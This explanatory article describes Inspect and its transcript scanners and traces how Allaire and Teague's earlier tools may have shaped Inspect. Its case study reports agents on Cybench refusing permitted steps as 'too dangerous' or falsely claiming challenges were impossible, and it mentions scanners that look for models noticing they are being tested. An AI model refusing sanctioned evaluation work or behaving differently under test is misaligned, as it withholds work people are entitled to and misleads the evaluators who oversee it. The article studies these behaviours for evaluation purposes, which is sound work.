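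The evidence for such faults is in the logs, but there is often too much to read. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 transcripts, and transcripts from AISI's tests often run to dozens of pages. AISI and Meridian have since built Inspect Scout, which searches transcripts automatically. CAISI writes in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* that it helped inform Scout's design.

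A scanner, the search function in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, reads a transcript and returns a result, much as a scorer does. Some scanners look for fixed phrases, and others use a language model to answer a question, such as whether a badly configured sandbox stopped the agent. The UK AI Security Institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* mentions scanners for signs that a model has detected that it is being tested, since it may then behave differently.

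*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), which Allaire and Teague co-wrote, describes a case study with Scout. The paper lists Teague under Meridian Labs, which confirms that he works there but not that he helped found it.

The researchers ran Cybench ten times, for a total of 400 attempts at its 40 challenges. Each agent could use a command line and Python in a sandbox, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The scores were unexpectedly low. When the researchers read some of the failures, they found that some agents had declined to take important steps, often calling them "too dangerous".

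In a database of 1,247 transcripts from four models, a search for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" missed refusals in other wording. A scanner written afterwards uses a language model to sort each transcript into one of four groups: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal and complete refusal.

To check the scanner, a researcher labelled 400 transcripts by hand. The scanner's F1 score for detecting whether a transcript contained a refusal was 0.998, where 1 is perfect. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where precision (P) is the share of flagged transcripts that contain a refusal and recall (R) is the share of transcripts containing a refusal that the scanner flags. The scanner chose the correct one of the four groups for 99.0% of the transcripts.

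These results are excellent, but parts of the account are inconsistent or unexplained. Dubois and colleagues name GPT-5 as the scanner's model but then give scores for Anthropic's Sonnet 4. They say they chose to label a quarter of the dataset, which would be about 312 transcripts rather than 400. They also don't explain why the database has 15 challenges when Cybench has 40.

They also changed the scanner after this check. Some agents had given up and claimed the challenge was impossible, and the new definition counts this as an indirect refusal. That is debatable, because an agent that wrongly thinks a challenge is impossible may lack skill rather than willingness. The scanner's published scores seem to predate this change. The researchers suggest rerunning the refused attempts but don't report a corrected Cybench score, so it isn't clear how much of the low performance was due to refusals.

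Refusals are also fairly easy to recognise. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) reports on Scout scanners that look for weaknesses in benchmarks. The share of transcripts that the scanners flagged generally followed the human ratings, but people who checked the flagged transcripts often found no fault. Such scanners are useful for deciding which transcripts a person should read first, but much less useful for a final count of faults.

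Scanners are also limited by what the log contains. *Transect* (2026) presents a newer tool that builds on Scout and reads Inspect's logs, including the work of sub-agents that the main agent starts. The tool can reconstruct that work only where the original log recorded it, so evaluators have to decide how much to save before they know what they will want to check.

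## What did Allaire and Teague carry over from their earlier tools?

When Inspect came out, Allaire and Teague had been building software together on and off for more than twenty years, much of it for writing and publishing. Parts of Inspect resemble those earlier tools, especially the way a researcher moves from a notebook to a repeatable command. Neither seems to have said publicly that the earlier tools shaped Inspect's design, so most of the evidence for their influence is the similarity between the products.

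### The earlier products

According to the Wikipedia article *Joseph J. Allaire*, Allaire created ColdFusion, a programming language and server for websites, in 1995. A ColdFusion page mixes ordinary HTML with tags that the server runs before sending the page. The company he founded to develop it went public in 1999, and Macromedia bought it in 2001.

Allaire began working with Teague in 2002, when they founded Onfolio with Adam Berrey to make tools for web research and publishing. Microsoft bought Onfolio in 2006, and while at Microsoft Allaire created Windows Live Writer, a program for writing blog posts. In 2008 Allaire, Teague and Paul DiCristina founded the company behind Lose It!, a weight-loss app that had about 17 million users by 2014.

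Allaire founded RStudio in 2009. Its main product, also called RStudio, puts an editor, a console and plots in one window for users of R, a programming language for statistics. From 2013 he worked on R Markdown, which combines text and R code in one file. He and Teague created its successor, Quarto, in 2021.

The article cites a GitHub list of contributors as its evidence for who created Quarto. Allaire also names Quarto and RStudio in the short biography that accompanies his *Case Study*, but he doesn't mention Teague there.

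### How Quarto makes a document repeatable

Suppose a researcher calculates a model's accuracy and copies the number into a report. If the data changes later, the number in the report will be wrong until someone remembers to update it. With Quarto, the researcher writes the text and the calculation in the same file:

````markdown
---
title: "Accuracy report"
format: html
---

The model's accuracy was:

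```{python}
import pandas as pd
pd.read_csv("scores.csv")["correct"].mean()
```
````

The command `quarto render report.qmd` runs the code from top to bottom, places each result below the code that produced it, and converts the file into a web page. Changing the `format` line produces a PDF or Word document instead. If the scores change, running the command again updates the number. Quarto doesn't preserve the data file or the package versions by itself, so repeating a report has some of the same limits as repeating an evaluation from its log.

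Allaire wrote his 2024 workshop slides, *Inspect*, as a Quarto file. He marked the code samples as display only, so Quarto never ran them. Two functions in the samples lack the colon that Python requires after a function's parameters, so Quarto would have stopped with an error if it had tried to run them.

### From a notebook to a named task

The capitals test can show the steps in Allaire's route from notebook to command line. First, the researcher compares two sets of instructions in a notebook:

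```python
tasks = [
    Task(
        dataset=csv_dataset("capitals.csv"),
        solver=[system_message(prompt), generate()],
        scorer=match(),
    )
    for prompt in ["brief.txt", "reasoned.txt"]
]
logs = eval(tasks, model="openai/gpt-6-luna")
```

The file `brief.txt` asks for the city's name only, and `reasoned.txt` lets the model reason first and end with the name. Next, the researcher turns the thing that varied into a parameter of a task function:

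```python
@task
def capitals(prompt="brief.txt"):
    return Task(
        dataset=csv_dataset("capitals.csv"),
        solver=[system_message(prompt), generate()],
        scorer=match(),
    )
```

Anyone with the file can now run either version without editing the code:

```bash
inspect eval capitals.py@capitals -T prompt=reasoned.txt --model openai/gpt-6-luna
```

The name after `@` selects a task from the file, and `-T` sets one of its parameters. If a suite should always include both versions, Allaire suggests writing a separate named task for each. `list_tasks()` then finds all the tasks in a folder, however the researchers have arranged their files, and `eval()` runs them.

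The same command works on a notebook file, so the researcher doesn't have to copy the task into a script and risk a mismatch like the one between the default graders in Allaire's two Honeycomb versions.

Task parameters are the closest match between Inspect and the earlier tools. Like an Inspect task, a Quarto document can have parameters with default values, which users change with an option such as `-P region:north`. R Markdown had parameters before Quarto did. In all three, the author decides which values users may want to change, and users can change them without editing the source file. Unlike Quarto, which produces a document for people to read, Inspect produces a log that people can read in a viewer or analyse with other programs.

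### The viewer, the editor and the published website

The command `inspect view` opens the log viewer, a web page that runs on the user's machine. Husain describes its main screen as a table of samples with the question, the target, the model's answer and the score. Clicking a row opens that sample, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Log Viewer* explains how to read its messages and the reasons for its score. By default, only the user's machine can reach the page, but the Institute's *inspect view* lists an option that opens it to other computers.

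The VS Code extension lets researchers do most of this without leaving the editor. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *VS Code Extension*, it has a panel that lists every task in the workspace and another for setting a task's options and parameters. The README in *inspect-vscode* adds that the extension saves these values for each task and opens the results beside the source code when a run finishes.

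Another command, `inspect view bundle`, copies the viewer and a set of logs into one folder. The user can put this folder on any web host that serves static files, such as GitHub Pages or Netlify. Readers can then look up the individual answers behind a published score without installing Inspect. However, the logs contain the questions and usually the right answers, so publishing them may spoil a test that future models are not supposed to have seen.

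Meridian Labs' Inspect Viz package makes interactive charts from the logs. A point on a chart can link to the published log it came from. Meridian Labs says users can create these charts in a notebook or a Quarto document, and its *Dashboards* covers publishing them with Quarto.

It isn't clear which of these tools Teague built. The pull-request counts from Ecosyste.ms cover the whole repository, with no separate count for the viewer. The machine-written profile from Exceeds AI credits the developer behind the "dragonstyle" account with rewriting the viewer in TypeScript and React in February 2025, and with adding live logs and task parameters to the VS Code extension that April. If the account is Teague's, he did much of the later work on the viewer and some of the work on the extension.

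The profile begins in October 2024, so it can't show who started either tool. Allaire's slides from earlier that year include screenshots of the viewer, and in September the developers added the option to publish logs as a website. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect Extensions* credits the VS Code extension to Meridian but doesn't name any individuals. The extension's marketplace address begins with "ukaisi", so AISI probably published it first.

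### How strong are the links?

| Part of Inspect | Earlier product | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and workshop slides | Quarto | Shared tool |
| Publishing charts from Inspect Viz | Quarto | Shared tool |
| Task parameters set from the command line | R Markdown and Quarto | Resemblance |
| Results beside the code in VS Code | RStudio | Resemblance |
| Logs published as a website | Onfolio, Windows Live Writer and Quarto | Resemblance |
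| Solvers | None | Allaire credits OpenAI Evals |

The shared tools are the firmest evidence, but they show little about the library's design. Ecosyste.ms lists Quarto's publishing software among the tools that build Inspect's documentation, but none of the packages it lists as requirements for Inspect itself come from Quarto or RStudio. Developers can use Quarto to write a manual for any kind of software, and Allaire and Teague had an obvious reason to choose it.

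Some of the resemblances are also weak. Many programming tools show results beside the code, and plenty of software can export a website. ColdFusion and Quarto both mix text with code, but an Inspect task doesn't work that way. Lose It! has no obvious connection to Inspect except that the same people worked on both.

The notebook workflow is more likely to have been carried over. Allaire had spent about ten years on tools that turn exploratory analysis into something other people can rerun, and he devoted several slides to the same problem in Inspect. It would be surprising if that experience had no effect. But he doesn't mention R Markdown or Quarto when he explains the workflow, and the description of his RStudio background comes from Husain's introduction to the lecture. Teague doesn't seem to have explained publicly why Inspect is designed as it is.

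### Other explanations

Existing evaluation frameworks account for part of the design. Allaire says he borrowed the solver, and Inspect's command line could have come from OpenAI Evals and EleutherAI's harness rather than from Quarto, since both already let users run a named test from the command line. These frameworks are a less likely source for the way Inspect lets users move gradually from a notebook to an evaluation suite, which Allaire presents as a goal in its own right.

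AISI's work best explains much of the rest of Inspect's design. Allaire and Teague's earlier products had nothing like a sandbox for an agent that may run dangerous commands. An institute that runs thousands of evaluations also needs suites and retries, no matter who writes its software. According to Husain's notes, AISI used Inspect for nearly all of its automated evaluations by 2025. AISI's researchers also have to read very long transcripts, which is sufficient reason to build a good log viewer.

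Users outside the core team have shaped much of Inspect's later development. Allaire wrote in his *Case Study* that the platform evolves with its users' needs and feedback, and Apollo reports getting features overnight. The UK AI Security Institute counts other governments' safety institutes and frontier labs among the early contributors.

The repository figures are consistent with this. Allaire's two accounts and "dragonstyle" opened only 55 of the 496 issues that Ecosyste.ms counted, or 11%, compared with 62% of the pull requests. Some of the people who opened the other issues work at AISI, and many issues report faults rather than suggest features, so the figures don't measure how much outsiders shaped the design.

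Outside requests are less likely to explain the notebook workflow, because Allaire was already teaching it in 2024. He has also kept some limits on Inspect's purpose. In the 2025 lecture he said that it had almost all of LangChain's tools, but that he didn't want to steer people towards using them for anything except evaluations.

AISI's needs probably determined most of what Inspect had to do. Allaire and Teague's background is more likely to have affected how researchers work with it, though the evidence doesn't show which details came from their background.

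### Vitals, the version for R

It is much easier to show that Inspect influenced Posit, the company formerly called RStudio. In a 2025 conference talk, Simon Couch described Posit's R package Vitals as a port of Inspect. Vitals has the same datasets, solvers, scorers, tasks and log viewer.

Couch's example tests a chatbot that answers questions about the conference schedule. The dataset is a spreadsheet with a question and some grading guidance in each row. The solver is the chatbot itself, which its author built with the R package ellmer. A language model grades the answers. The chatbot got six of eight questions right. Couch opened one of the failures in the log viewer, a question about talks on making R data packages. The chatbot had searched the schedule but missed the relevant talk.

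This use differs from AISI's. Couch wants developers to find out whether a change to their product made it better or worse. Couch thinks they can rely on their own impressions at first, and that formal tests become useful once they keep seeing the same errors. Allaire's researchers also start by exploring, but they end with a suite they can run on each new model.

Vitals shares code with Inspect as well as ideas. It includes a copy of Inspect's viewer, according to *Package system files*, a note in the package. Vitals's developers have changed one part of the copy, which handles requests for several logs at once. Vitals can also run Claude Code and Codex by calling Meridian's Inspect SWE package from R through reticulate, an R interface to Python that Allaire worked on at RStudio.
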